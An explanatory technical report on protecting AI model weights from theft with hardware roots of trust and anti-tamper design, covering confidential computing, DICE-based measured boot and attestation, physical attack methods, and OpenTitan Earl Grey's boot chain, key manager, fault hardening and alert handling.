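# Open-source hardware roots of trust and anti-tamper hardware against the theft of AI model weights

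## What a hardware root of trust protects and what a weight thief needs

A hardware root of trust is a small chip, or a block of circuits inside a larger chip, that checks the first code a machine runs and guards the secret keys that the machine's other protections depend on. It is called a root of trust because the rest of the machine relies on it without verifying it. Most are proprietary, but two open-source designs now ship in products. OpenTitan is a separate security chip in Chromebooks, and Caliptra is a block that chip makers build into data-center processors.

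*MJOLNIR* (MacDonald, Lundin and colleagues, 2026) points out that a flaw in these parts can let an attacker get past the start-up checks, extract keys or forge evidence about what a machine is running. A flaw in the circuits or the permanent start-up code stays in every device already made.

AI developers care about roots of trust because they want to protect model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and that encode what it can do. According to the research organization RAND (2024), the weights of the leading models take up terabytes, and a thief who copies them avoids the expense of training as well as the data collection and research behind the model. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million, and Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million. To run the stolen model, the thief needs only computing power for inference (using a model, as opposed to training it) and the model's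 architecture, which the thief may be able to work out from the structure of the weights. The developer can then no longer monitor or restrict what anyone does with the model.

### Where the weights sit unencrypted

A careful developer encrypts the weight file before storing it. The file must be decrypted before the model can run, because a neural network multiplies its inputs by the actual values of its weights. Methods for computing on encrypted data exist, but according to *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a white paper by Pattern Labs and Anthropic on protecting models in use, they were not yet mature enough for AI inference at full scale.

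On an ordinary server, a program on the main processor (the CPU) reads the encrypted weight file and decrypts it into host memory, the memory modules on the server's board. The weights then cross PCIe, the standard connection between a CPU and its add-on devices, to a graphics processor (GPU), which does most of the arithmetic. The GPU keeps them in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips beside it in the same package, and its compute cores read them repeatedly as the model runs. A large model is split across several GPUs, which exchange data over fast links such as NVIDIA's NVLink. An ordinary server doesn't encrypt any of this data in host memory or at any later stage.

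Confidential computing protects part of that path. It runs the work inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of a processor whose memory the machine's operator can't access. The hardware enforces this restriction, and a remote party can check what code is inside the TEE before sending it any secrets. According to an engineering post by Tinfoil (2026), confidential computing on machines with NVIDIA GPUs encrypts CPU memory, PCIe traffic and, from the Blackwell generation on, NVLink traffic.

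| Where the weights are | Ordinary server | Confidential computing switched on |
|---|---|---|
| Storage | Encrypted, if the developer chose to | Encrypted |
| Host memory | Unencrypted | Encrypted |
| PCIe, from CPU to GPU | Unencrypted | Encrypted |
| NVLink, between GPUs | Unencrypted | Encrypted from Blackwell on |
| HBM | Unencrypted | Unencrypted |
| Compute cores | Unencrypted | Unencrypted |

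Leaving HBM unencrypted keeps the GPU fast, and Tinfoil finds basically no slowdown in computation once the data has arrived. Access controls in the GPU still keep the host's software out, and the chip package protects against physical probing. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a study of NVIDIA's H100 GPU, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026) write that the GPU's dense wiring and protective layers make probing difficult and likely to ruin the chip. They put such attacks outside the threat model. By contrast, the RTX PRO 6000 GPU has memory chips outside the package, and NVIDIA's release notes list the traffic to those chips as encrypted. A thief who got through the H100's package while the machine was running would find the weights unencrypted and would not need a key.

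Such protections are also being extended to more hardware. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* describes a Vera Rubin rack that joins 72 GPUs, 36 CPUs and the links between them into a single security domain.

### A terabyte of file and 32 bytes of key

A model with one trillion parameters, each stored in one byte, takes up one terabyte, and encrypting it barely changes its size. A 256-bit key, the usual length for strong encryption, is 32 bytes, or about 31 billion times smaller than the model file.

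Sending the one-terabyte file out over a one-gigabit connection takes more than two hours at full speed. RAND thinks the file's size helps the defender, because large transfers are easier to notice and block. The key can be written in 64 characters, so a monitor that watches for large transfers won't catch it leaving. A thief who already has the encrypted file needs only the key. Without it the file is unusable, because there are about 10^77 possible keys, far too many to try.

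The encrypted file is usually easier to get than the key. Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that developers can keep the file in ordinary cloud storage, under weaker security than the machines that run the model. They also warn that thieves could copy the file now and hold it until the key leaks or somebody breaks the cipher. The developer can't recall a stolen copy, and the old key will still decrypt it even if the developer later changes the key.

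Developers commonly encrypt the weights with a data key, then encrypt (or "wrap") the data key with a second key. The wrapping key stays inside a key management service, a server or cloud product that performs operations with keys but doesn't give them out. A thief therefore needs only permission to have the service unwrap the data key, not the wrapping key itself. Confidential computing makes that permission depend on proof of what a machine is running, and the proof begins at the root of trust.

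### Three boot stages, one of them changed

Take a server that starts in three stages. Stage A is a boot loader, stage B is an operating system, and stage C is the program that decrypts and runs the model. Before all of them comes a short piece of code that the manufacturer fixed in read-only memory, as part of the root of trust. (OpenTitan and Caliptra divide their own start-up differently, but on the same principle.)

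Under *secure boot*, each start-up stage runs the next only if the next stage's digital signature is valid. Read-only code checks stage A's signature using a public key stored in memory that nobody can rewrite. A then checks stage B, and B checks stage C. If someone alters B, its signature is no longer valid and start-up stops at A.

In *measured boot*, each stage also records a cryptographic hash of the next stage before running it. A hash is a short fingerprint of fixed length, and changing a single bit of the input gives an entirely different one.

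The Device Identifier Composition Engine (DICE), a standard from the industry body Trusted Computing Group, turns those hashes into keys. Every device holds a random value, the Unique Device Secret (UDS), which is out of reach once the read-only code has finished. Google's *Open Profile for DICE* fills in details that the standard leaves open. Under that profile, each stage receives a new 32-byte secret:

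```
secret for A = KDF(UDS,          H(A))
secret for B = KDF(secret for A, H(B))
secret for C = KDF(secret for B, H(C))
```

KDF is a key derivation function, which mixes its inputs so that nobody can recover them from the result. H is the hash of a stage's code, the configuration, the authority whose signatures the device accepts, the operating mode (normal, debug or recovery, for example) and an optional hidden value. The formal name for each derived secret is Compound Device Identifier. A stage has to destroy or lock away its secret before it hands control to the next.

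Now change one line of B and let it run anyway. The table follows both start-ups, with made-up values cut to four digits.

| | Approved software | Stage B changed |
|---|---|---|
| Hash of A | 7a31 | 7a31 |
| Secret for A | 1fc4 | 1fc4 |
| Hash of B | 52c8 | e094 |
| Secret for B | b6d0 | 03af |
| Hash of C | 9e17 | 9e17 |
| Secret for C | 48fa | d52b |
| Request for the weight key | Granted | Rejected |

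Stage C is the same program in both columns, but its secret differs because it depends on everything that ran earlier. The altered B can't compute the old value b6d0 because it would need A's secret, which is gone by the time B starts.

The last row of the table depends on *attestation*, a signed statement from hardware of its identity and the code it has loaded. The device derives a pair of signing keys from each secret. Each stage's key signs a certificate for the next stage's key, which also contains the next stage's measurements. The chain leads back to a key that an outside authority certified when the device was made. In the IETF's *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, which defines the roles in such an exchange, the server is the "attester" and these certificates are its "evidence". A "verifier" checks the evidence for the "relying party", here the key service, which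 must decide whether to trust the server.

Stage C sends its evidence to the key service with a public key that it has just generated and signed. With the approved software, every hash is on the service's list, so the service encrypts the data key to C's new public key and sends it back. Only C can decrypt the reply, so intercepting it or replaying an old request doesn't reveal the data key. With the changed software, the certificate for B contains e094, which is not on the list, so the service doesn't send the key. An altered B could report a false hash for C, which B measures, but not for itself, because A measured B before B ran.

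An attacker may get a modified B to run despite secure boot by causing an electrical disturbance at the right moment, so that A skips the signature check. A simpler attack is to install an older version of B that has a genuine signature and a publicly known flaw. A signature check alone accepts that version, so designers add counters that block old versions. Measured boot gives a second chance to catch it, because the old version has a different hash and the key service can leave that hash off its list of accepted hashes.

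Legitimate updates change the hashes too, so somebody has to keep the list current. If a device encrypted data for its own later use with a key that depended on the hashes, every update would make that data unreadable. Google's profile therefore has a second secret for "sealing" such data. It depends only on the signing authority, the mode and the hidden value, so it survives an update. This secret protects weights less well, because every version from the same authority gets the same one, including the old version with the flaw, unless the design mixes in a version number.

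### Attackers and physical methods

RAND lists 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords to a military takeover of the building. Four kinds of attacker matter most for hardware.

A remote intruder uses stolen passwords or software flaws and may gain full control of a server's operating system. TEEs protect well against this because even the operating system can't access their memory. An insider already has legitimate access, and the experts RAND interviewed generally agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk.

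A data-center operator or a member of its staff has physical control of the machines and can replace firmware, swap parts and attach equipment between components. Developers who rent computing power from a cloud company have to consider this case even if they trust the company. Pattern Labs and Anthropic assume an attacker who controls everything outside the TEE.

The fourth attacker is a thief who takes hardware to a laboratory and works on it undisturbed. In *Tamper Resistance* (1996), Ross Anderson and Markus Kuhn distinguished occasional from unsupervised access. They wrote that a service engineer could disable the tamper protection of a bank's security module on one visit and take the keys on the next. Banks didn't worry, because they kept the modules under observation in a computer room and closely controlled service visits. A thief in a laboratory avoids those controls, but a GPU pulled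 from its rack loses power and the weights in its memory, so the thief is mainly after secrets that remain stored without power. The best of these is the device's attestation key, which lets a fake machine sign evidence that looks genuine and request the weight key from the key service.

Physical methods differ mostly in how far into the hardware they reach. A *side-channel attack* takes measurements while a chip handles a secret, such as its power use, radio emissions or timing, without altering the chip. *SoK* (Harrison, Jessurun and Tehranipoor, 2024), a survey of attacks on circuit boards, distinguishes leaks that reveal a key after very few measurements, which designers must avoid, from leaks that take many thousands of operations to reveal one. Frequent key changes help against the slower leaks.

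*Fault injection* disturbs the chip with a voltage change, an electromagnetic pulse or a laser so that it skips or corrupts a step. Skipping just the signature check is enough for an attack to succeed. Designers therefore repeat important checks with random delays in between, so that an attacker has to defeat several in a row without knowing when each will run.

*Bus probing* taps the wires between chips. The attacker may only listen, or may insert an interposer, a board placed between two components to observe or alter the traffic. Harrison and colleagues stress that good encryption with an integrity check and replay protection defeats bus probing no matter how delicate the probe is, so they advise designers to start with these protections before adding sensors.

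*Invasive probing* means opening the package and working on the silicon die with microscopic needles or ion beams. Harrison and colleagues estimate that the features on a circuit board are a hundred to a million times larger than those on a chip, so the tools for attacking a die cost far more and fewer people can use them. The makers of a games console can reasonably ignore the threat for that reason, but Harrison and colleagues call attacks on chips realistic when the adversary is a nation-state, and RAND's highest security level for AI systems is meant for such adversaries. Gu and colleagues nevertheless put opening the package out of scope for NVIDIA's GPUs, and the Caliptra specification also excludes it, so neither design is claimed to protect the die itself against a state laboratory.

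### On the board or inside the processor

The location of the root of trust matters because of bus probing. A discrete root of trust is a separate chip on the circuit board, so information about what the main processor is running must reach it over wires. The best-known example is the discrete Trusted Platform Module (TPM), which stores boot measurements and releases secrets only if those measurements are correct. Trusted Computing Group's *TPM Active Interposer Mitigation Guidance for Data Centers* (2026), a draft for public comment, describes what an interposer on those wires can do. The interposer can replace the true measurements with false ones, so that the TPM attests to software that never ran. It can also send its own commands, and a TPM that doesn't authenticate the sender may reply with the secrets.

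An integrated root of trust is a block inside the processor's own package, so an attacker can't reach its connections from the board. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra*, the specification for such a block, says that an attacker with reasonable skill can bypass the detection functions of a discrete chip, while an embedded one sets "a much higher detection bar". But every processor maker has to add the block to its own design, and outsiders have to trust that the maker did it faithfully. If the block has a permanent flaw, the owner has to replace an expensive processor instead of a separate chip that might cost a few dollars.

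Servers often have both an integrated and a discrete root of trust. The Trusted Computing Group's draft uses the integrated one to secure the discrete one. The processor uses a DICE identity to open an encrypted session with the TPM, and a remote verifier can check that the session connects the right two parts. An interposer then captures only encrypted traffic. If it drops or alters a message, the processor's firmware detects this and invalidates the current DICE keys.

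### Vaults, alarms and seals

Besides using mathematical defenses and choosing where to place the parts, a designer can protect the enclosure around the hardware. In *Physical Security Devices for Computer Subsystems* (2000), a survey from IBM, Weingart sorted such protections by what they do when somebody breaks in.

Like a bank vault, *tamper-resistant* hardware makes an attack slow and difficult, through thick steel, hard coatings or very small size. Its weakness is that the owner may never find out about a successful break-in if the thief leaves little trace.

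*Tamper-evident* hardware shows a detectable trace when someone opens or alters it. Examples include brittle seals and white paint that bleeds red when scratched. It does not prevent tampering, and it is useless without regular inspections. Even a prompt inspection cannot recover weights that a thief has already copied. Tamper-evident hardware works best on top of a barrier that takes time to break through, because an inspector may then find the traces before the thief reaches the weights.

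*Tamper-responding* hardware uses sensors to detect an intrusion and responds, usually by erasing its keys (zeroization). The US standard for cryptographic modules, FIPS 140-3, has its strictest physical requirements at Level 4, where IBM's coprocessors are the classic case. A key's small size helps the thief, but it also lets a circuit wipe a 32-byte key almost at once. The circuit still has to finish before an attacker can disable it. Weingart described shaped explosive charges that penetrate at up to 25,000 feet per second and could knock out the erasing circuit before it acts. Weingart also described memory chips that hold their contents for seconds to hours without power when cooled below freezing. An AI accelerator has a harder problem than a bank's security module because erasing the key leaves the decrypted weights in HBM, and those must be erased too.

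### What a correct boot does not prove

Attestation establishes which code a machine loaded, but no root of trust shows whether that code has flaws or whether the people with authorized access are honest.

Stage C has to accept data from outside, such as users' requests and replies from the key service. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that a mistake in how a program reads such data could let an attacker run code inside the TEE. Every hash would still be correct, because C was the approved program when B measured it, and the key service would already have released the key. The Trusted Computing Group makes the same point about the earlier stages in its draft, noting that firmware with a genuine signature from its maker can contain bugs. Publishing the source code helps, provided that outsiders can rebuild the program and get the same hash. The key service must also stop accepting a version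 once somebody finds a flaw in it. Otherwise, a thief can run the flawed version and collect the key with valid evidence.

The people who administer the system are harder to check. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe an intruder who takes over a developer's administrator account with a cloud provider. From that account, the intruder can see where the encrypted weights are stored and which key protects them, and can gain permission to decrypt them with one edit to the access policy, without involving the attested server. A dishonest administrator could do the same without breaking in. The white paper suggests moving the key service into its own TEE, logging every use of the key, and keeping the service offline except when a server has to load the model. An administrator who can approve new software for that TEE could still gain access to the key.

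## OpenTitan Earl Grey: how the chip boots, keeps keys and reacts to attack

OpenTitan grew out of Google's dissatisfaction with other companies' security chips. According to Google's *Fabrication begins for production OpenTitan silicon* (2025), it had been shipping devices with bought-in roots of trust since 2009, but the vendors gave it little or no access to their source code. By 2014 it had decided that it needed its own design. Google could inspect the design of its Titan chips, such as the Titan M in Pixel phones, but outsiders still had to take it on trust.

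Google and lowRISC, a nonprofit in Cambridge, England, started an open counterpart, OpenTitan, in 2018 with commercial and academic partners. They announced it in November 2019, and lowRISC still looks after it. The published source includes tests, firmware and the register-transfer level (RTL) code from which engineers generate a chip's circuits. The Apache 2.0 license lets anyone read the design, change it or have it manufactured.

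OpenTitan has two main designs. Earl Grey, the one now in products, is a discrete chip mounted separately on a circuit board. Darjeeling is a block to be built into a larger processor. Ciani, Parisi and colleagues (2024) point out in *Unleashing OpenTitan's Potential* that the larger chip's manufacturing process may not offer the flash memory and fuses that Earl Grey relies on. Darjeeling was still unfinished when they wrote, so they developed an embeddable version of Earl Grey, which took up 1.7 of the 7.28 square millimeters of their test design. According to OpenTitan's project history, the chip company Rivos announced in October 2025 that it had provisioned a root of trust built on Darjeeling, which means giving the chip its keys and identity.

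### From fixed code to the owner's firmware

Earl Grey is a complete small computer on one chip. It has a 32-bit processor core called Ibex, flash memory for firmware, working memory, one-time-programmable (OTP) memory whose bits can be set only once, and circuits that speed up encryption, hashing and signature checks.

Two parties control what runs on Earl Grey. The *silicon creator* has the chip made and puts the first keys into it. The *silicon owner* supplies the firmware for the chip's everyday work. One company may be both, but only the owner can change during the chip's life.

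OpenTitan's *Secure Boot* describes the start-up sequence. The processor first runs code from the ROM, which holds about 32 kB of instructions that nobody can change after manufacture. At power-on, a memory protection unit lets the processor execute code only from the ROM. The ROM code does little except check the next stage, ROM_EXT ("ROM extension"), which is stored in flash so that the creator can update it. Flash has room for two copies of ROM_EXT. The ROM code tries the copy with the higher security version first and falls back on the other if the signature is invalid.

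Each copy starts with a manifest, a header that includes the signature and the public key for checking it. An attacker could sign a malicious ROM_EXT with their own key and put the matching public key in its manifest, so the ROM accepts a key only if the same key is in OTP memory. OpenTitan's *Root Keys in OTP (Earl Grey)* describes eight OTP slots, four for conventional ECDSA keys and four for the newer SLH-DSA type. A slot can go from blank to provisioned to revoked but never back, so the creator can retire a stolen key even on chips already in use. Before using any key, the ROM checks a hash of all the slots in case someone has altered one.

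The ROM then computes the hash (or digest) that the signature has to match. OpenTitan's *Mask ROM Signature Verification Module* gives the formula, which in slightly simplified notation is:

```
digest = SHA256(facts read from the hardware || rest of the image)
```

The facts can include the chip's identifier and its life-cycle state, and the image's signer chooses which of them the signature depends on. For example, if the creator signs a debugging version of ROM_EXT for one faulty chip and somebody copies it to another, the ROM on the second chip reads a different identifier, computes a different digest and rejects the signature.

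Once the check succeeds, the ROM makes ROM_EXT executable and jumps to it. ROM_EXT repeats the procedure for the first part of the owner's firmware, a bootloader called BL0, using the owner's public keys. Before handing control to BL0, ROM_EXT blocks writes to the creator's regions of memory and locks access to other critical parts of the chip. The owner can add any number of stages after BL0.

The owner's firmware sometimes needs a service that only ROM_EXT can perform, such as changing the chip's owner. The keys for doing so are inaccessible by the time the owner's firmware runs, so it writes a request to a small memory that survives a reset, then restarts the chip. ROM_EXT handles the request during the next boot.

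### Why the ROM checks two signatures

A chip designed today may still be in use in 20 years, and its ROM will still check signatures the same way. By then a quantum computer may be able to forge ECDSA signatures. An attacker who forged the first signature checked at boot could run their own code before any software the owner installs. *Post-Quantum Secure Boot on OpenTitan* (2024), by engineers at the security company zeroRISC, explains why the project chose SLH-DSA, also known as SPHINCS+, to protect against this.

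SLH-DSA depends only on hash functions, which cryptographers have studied for a long time. The main alternatives use lattices, a newer basis for cryptography. Their signatures are shorter, but the engineers worried that someone would find a new attack on a scheme they could never replace. They had a recent example in SIKE, an algorithm from another family that was broken after years of analysis in the US government's post-quantum cryptography competition. Other hash-based schemes were smaller and faster, but they rely on a supply of one-time keys. An organization that restored an old backup of its signing system could use one of those keys twice, which would immediately break the scheme's security.

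The main drawback of SLH-DSA is the size of its signatures. Each takes up about 8 kB, while an older version of the build settings kept by Open Secura, a Google project that reuses OpenTitan, limited the whole of ROM_EXT to 64 KiB. Checking a signature takes about 9.3 milliseconds, according to zeroRISC's follow-up post, *Landing SPHINCS+ on OpenTitan*.

The creator decides at manufacture whether a chip requires SLH-DSA. If it does, the ROM also requires a valid ECDSA signature. The project kept the ECDSA check because the SLH-DSA code was new, and a bug in it could otherwise have made the chip weaker than it was with ECDSA alone.

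### Old firmware and new owners

Earl Grey also has to block rollback, the reinstallation of old firmware that has a valid signature but a known flaw. Suppose an owner finds a flaw in version 4 of BL0 and releases version 5. Once version 5 runs properly, the owner's firmware sends ROM_EXT a request to raise the minimum version to 5. From then on, ROM_EXT will not start version 4.

The chip's owner can be changed only with the current owner's cooperation. In OpenTitan's *Ownership Transfer*, the current owner first wipes its secrets and sends the chip a signed unlock request. Then either the current owner or the creator signs the new owner's public keys. ROM_EXT checks that signature, erases the old owner's flash, generates a new random secret for the new owner and stores the new keys. The old owner's keys stay on the chip until the new owner's firmware has started successfully, in case there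 is a problem with the new keys. While the chip is between owners, ROM_EXT must disable key derivation before it starts any later code.

The creator can approve a new owner but can't unlock a chip that still has an owner. So when a company buys or resells servers, neither the manufacturer nor a previous owner can simply take back control of a chip. The owner still has to trust the creator, because the creator's ROM_EXT runs before the owner's firmware on every boot.

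### Life-cycle states

A factory must be able to unlock a chip for testing without letting a thief do so later. Earl Grey records its current life cycle state in OTP memory, where transitions can't be reversed. The table lists the states in OpenTitan's *Device Life Cycle*, except one for corrupted values.

| State | Use | Debugging |
|---|---|---|
| RAW | Blank chip | Off |
| TEST_LOCKED | Transport between factories | Off |
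| TEST_UNLOCKED | Manufacturing tests | On |
| DEV | Firmware development | On, but not the factory test functions |
| PROD | Normal operation | Off |
| PROD_END | Normal operation, with no way back to debugging | Off |
| RMA | Failure analysis by the creator | On |
| SCRAP | End of life | Off, and the processor can't run code |

The most obvious target for an attacker is the transition from PROD to RMA ("return material authorization"), which turns full debugging back on. It requires a 128-bit token that is unique to each chip and controlled by the creator. An attacker can't realistically guess the token, because the chip allows only 24 transitions and attempts in total. OpenTitan's *Theory of Operation* for the life-cycle controller specifies that the chip counts each attempt before checking the token, so cutting the power during the check doesn't give the attacker an extra guess.

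Stealing the token from the creator doesn't expose the owner's secrets either. The hardware erases the owner's flash before it allows the transition, and the life-cycle state is one of the inputs to the chip's keys, so a chip in RMA can't regenerate the keys it had in PROD. An owner who doesn't want to rely on this can ask for chips in PROD_END, but the creator can't unlock a faulty one to diagnose it.

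### From root key to owner key

Earl Grey has a dedicated circuit, the key manager, for the chain of secrets that DICE prescribes. The chain begins with a root key, which the creator writes into OTP memory at manufacture and which no software can read afterwards. OpenTitan's *Identities and Root Keys* defines three steps. Each one passes the previous key and some further inputs through KMAC, a keyed hash function, and yields a new 256-bit key:

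```
CreatorRootKey       = KMAC(RootKey,
                            hardware secret, hash of ROM,
                            chip state, device ID, binding 1)
OwnerIntermediateKey = KMAC(CreatorRootKey,
                            creator seed, binding 2)
OwnerKey             = KMAC(OwnerIntermediateKey,
                            owner seed, binding 3)
```

The hardware secret is part of the chip's logic gates. The chip state consists of the life-cycle state and the debug mode. The two seeds are secret values in separate areas of flash, and ROM_EXT replaces the owner seed when the chip changes owner. To recompute the owner key outside the chip, an attacker would therefore have to extract secrets from the OTP memory, the gates and the flash.

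The bindings tie the keys to software. The key manager runs through the chain twice, with different bindings. For attestation, binding 1 is a hash of the settings in OTP memory, binding 2 a hash of ROM_EXT, and binding 3 a measurement of the owner's firmware and configuration. For sealing (encrypting data that the chip itself will need later), the bindings are tags that normally stay the same when the software changes. The effects of four changes are as follows:

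| Change | Attestation keys | Sealing keys |
|---|---|---|
| Owner updates its firmware | New owner key | No change |
| Creator updates ROM_EXT | New from the second step on | No change |
| Chip gets a new owner | New owner key | New owner key |
| Chip goes from PROD to RMA | All new | All new |

ROM_EXT uses the attestation keys to build the certificate chain for a remote verifier. The first key yields the chip's identity, which must match a certificate issued at manufacture. The second yields a signing key that represents ROM_EXT, and the third yields a signing key that represents the owner's firmware. Software briefly handles the private signing keys, and each stage must clear its own key before later code can access it.

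Software never handles the root key or the three keys in the formulas. It fills in the bindings, locks them, and triggers the key manager's next step. OpenTitan's *Theory of Operation* for the key manager specifies that the result of each step stays hidden from software. When the owner's firmware needs a key, for instance to encrypt a file, it gives the key manager an identifier, a version number and an arbitrary value called a salt. The key manager derives a key from the hidden owner key and either returns it or loads it directly into an encryption circuit. If a bug lets an attacker read the chip's memory, the attacker may find derived keys there, but can't use them to work out the owner key or the root key. An attacker who has taken over the firmware can still request keys from the key manager, just as the firmware did.

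The version number stops old, flawed firmware from decrypting the owner's current secrets. Every BL0 manifest sets the highest key version that its release may use, and ROM_EXT locks that limit into the key manager. After fixing a flaw, the owner can raise the limit from 2 to 3 and re-encrypt its secrets under version 3. If somebody then starts the flawed release, it can't derive the version 3 key.

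These limits don't apply to the creator. The sealing keys are designed to survive ROM_EXT updates, so someone who stole the creator's signing keys could write a ROM_EXT that sets the usual tags and then derives the owner's sealing keys. The attestation keys would be different, so a remote key service that checks them could refuse to send anything new, but it couldn't protect secrets the owner had already sealed on the chip.

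The OTP memory stores the root key in two parts, both encrypted so that someone who reads the fuses doesn't immediately get the key. But the encryption uses a constant that is the same in every chip because, as OpenTitan acknowledges, the chip has no other permanent place for a secret. The documentation mentions a physically unclonable function as an attractive alternative. This is a circuit whose random manufacturing variations yield a secret, so the chip can measure the secret each time instead of storing it.

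### Hardened booleans

Most programs represent false as 0 and true as 1, which differ in a single bit. If a program stores the result of a signature check this way, an attacker who flips that bit with a voltage pulse or a laser makes an invalid signature pass as valid.

OpenTitan's security-critical code uses two odd-looking numbers, 0x739 for true and 0x1d4 for false. In binary they are:

```
true     0x739    111 0011 1001
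false    0x1d4    001 1101 0100
differ            110 1110 1101
```

The last line has a 1 at each of the eight bits where the two values differ. To turn one value into the other, an attacker has to flip exactly these eight bits and leave the other three alone. Flipping only the last bit of 0x1d4 gives 0x1d5, which is neither true nor false, so a program that tests for both values can detect the error. OpenTitan's *Software APIs* notes that the values are short enough for the processor to load in one instruction and that they are deliberately not complements of each other. This is probably because, with complements, a fault that inverted every bit would turn false into true.

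The encoding does not protect against an attacker who makes the processor skip the test. MacDonald and colleagues note that ROM_EXT therefore checks some values again immediately after a first test has matched them. An ordinary programmer or an optimizing compiler would remove the second check as redundant.

The comparison at the end of a signature check gets stronger protection because everything else in secure boot depends on it. According to the zeroRISC posts, the ROM must build up a particular 32-bit number during this comparison, rather than produce a yes or no. Without that number, the flash stays locked and the next stage can't run. The ROM has the number only in pieces, one for each word of the values it compares. Each time two words match, it combines the next piece into the result with exclusive-or (XOR), which gives 1 where two bits differ.

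Here is a small version with four-bit numbers. The unlocking value is 1101, and its pieces are 1010, 0110 and 0001:

```
all three words match:     1010 XOR 0110 XOR 0001 = 1101   unlocks
attacker skips the second: 1010 XOR 0001          = 1011   stays locked
```

A mismatch sets the result to all ones, so an attacker can't produce the right value by carefully choosing wrong words. When a chip requires SLH-DSA, the two signature checks and the OTP setting that turns SLH-DSA on each contribute part of that value. Skipping one check or corrupting the setting leaves the ROM with a useless value.

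### Protection in the circuits

*SCRAMBLE-CFI* (Nasahl and Mangard, 2023) examines what a fault in each part of the chip could do. Error-detecting codes accompany data in memory, on the internal connections and in the processor's registers, so the chip detects most flipped bits. The processor also calculates the address of the next instruction twice and raises an error if the results differ. The chip has two copies of some important registers.

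They found the weakest protection in the processor core, where a fault can change what an instruction does. Earl Grey guards against this with lockstep, in which a second Ibex core runs the same program a few cycles behind the first and a circuit compares their outputs. Lockstep works well but more than doubles the processor's area. Nasahl and Mangard proposed a smaller scheme that encrypts each function differently, so that a processor diverted into the wrong function reads gibberish. It increased area by less than 4% and running time by about 7%. They say it doesn't stop an attacker from sending a branch the wrong way within a function, so hardened booleans would still have been needed.

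Their scheme builds on Earl Grey's existing memory scrambling. The chip encrypts data with a fast, shortened version of the PRINCE cipher before storing it in flash or working memory. A thief who opens the package and reads the memory cells finds only scrambled bits. In 2023 the hardware could scramble flash, but the project had not yet written the supporting software and left flash scrambling off.

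The main defense against side-channel attacks is *masking*. A masked circuit splits each secret into random parts and computes on them separately, so its power use at any moment reveals little about the secret. All the key manager's derivations go through the KMAC circuit, which is masked. The circuit for the older SHA-2 hash functions is unmasked, which makes it slightly faster. The ROM uses SHA-2 to check signatures, where all the data is public.

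### Alarms and escalation

When one of these checks fails, the circuit involved sends an alert to the alert handler, a separate block that can act even if an attacker has taken over the processor.

An attacker might first try to cut an alert wire or hold it low, which the design makes difficult. According to OpenTitan's *Theory of Operation* for the alert handler, every signal travels on two wires that must always have opposite values, and equal values count as an alarm. The handler also tests the connections at random times and raises an alarm if a circuit doesn't respond. If the handler stops sending regular tests to the circuits that carry out the response to an alarm, those circuits treat it as disabled and start the response on their own.

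Software sorts the alerts into four classes, A to D, and sets the response to each. It can require a certain number of alerts before anything happens, or give the processor a limited time to deal with the problem. In the default settings that OpenTitan's *Mask ROM Shutdown Module* suggests for chips in production, a single class A alert is enough. Class A covers serious errors in the OTP memory, the key manager and the encryption circuits, among others. The response then runs through four phases:

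1. The processor receives an interrupt that it can't ignore.
2. The chip wipes its secrets.
3. The life-cycle controller disables the chip's functions, as if it were in the SCRAP state.
4. The chip resets.

The wipe begins within a few clock cycles. It clears the working keys in the key manager and sensitive registers elsewhere, but leaves the root key in OTP memory. The SCRAP condition is temporary, so the chip starts normally at the next power-on and derives the same keys again. OpenTitan states that permanent SCRAP is a manufacturing decision, not a response to attack.

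Earl Grey can restart after an alert because a chip that destroyed itself at every alert would fail whenever its power supply became unstable. But a thief with the chip in a laboratory can cause a fault, trigger an alarm, restart the chip and try again as often as necessary. The alarms also don't work while the chip has no power. Earl Grey is therefore a tamper-responding device only in a limited sense, compared with a security module that permanently erases its stored keys when someone drills into it.

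Roots of trust commonly have sensors that detect abnormal voltage and temperature. Ciani and colleagues list anti-tamper sensors among the parts that depend on the manufacturing process and may not be available to researchers. Earl Grey has alert lines for its sensors, but the suggested defaults put them in class C, for which the ROM sets no response. An owner who wants the chip to shut down when a sensor trips has to make sure that ROM_EXT or the owner's firmware changes that setting.

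### Chromebooks and data centers

Earl Grey's designers froze its RTL in June 2023 and sent the chip for manufacture that November. Validated samples followed in February 2024. The Taiwanese chip maker Nuvoton began production a year later, and Google expected the chip to appear in Chromebooks later in 2025 and in data centers shortly afterwards.

On March 4, 2026, Google announced in *OpenTitan shipping in production* (2026) that Chromebooks with the chip were on sale. It said it was also working on deploying OpenTitan in its data centers and expected to finish later that year. The project's July 2026 roadmap and the paper by MacDonald and colleagues mention only Chromebooks as products with the chip, so the data-center deployment had probably not happened by then.

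The roadmap (OpenTitan, 2026) also introduces a successor, Earl Grey 2. Its processor will optionally support CHERI, which attaches limits to every pointer (a value that gives a location in memory). If a bug makes the program read or write beyond those limits, the hardware stops it. The project says that more than half of the vulnerabilities that AI tools now help attackers find and exploit involve memory errors of this general kind.

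Earl Grey 2 will also have faster circuits for the lattice-based algorithms ML-DSA and ML-KEM, with protection against side-channel and fault attacks. A newer manufacturing process should keep the chip about the same size. The chip will also add an I3C connection, meant particularly for data centers. Design work is due to continue in public through the first half of 2027.

The move to lattices partly reverses the choice the project made for the first chip. The development version of the ROM already checks ML-DSA signatures instead of SLH-DSA ones. It also still requires an ECDSA signature, so an attacker who found a flaw in the lattice mathematics would still need a quantum computer or the creator's ECDSA key to forge a ROM_EXT.

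### What the chip does in an AI server

A discrete root of trust in a server can check the host's firmware before the main processor runs it. Ciani and colleagues describe this as a feature of Google's own Titan design, which verifies a machine's earliest start-up code and can restore firmware securely. OpenPRoT, open-source firmware that MacDonald and colleagues examined, verifies the firmware of a server's other components before letting them start. These checks matter for weights because an intruder who changes the host's firmware gets control before the operating system and its defenses load.

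The chip also gives the machine an identity that is hard to copy, because the signing keys are derived from a root key that never leaves the chip. A key service can use this identity to distinguish a server in the developer's fleet from an impostor. However, the certificates that ROM_EXT produces describe only Earl Grey's own code. To give the key service any information about the host, the owner's firmware on the chip has to measure the host's software and sign the result. Those measurements pass over wires on the circuit board, where an interposer could alter them unless the owner adds protection.

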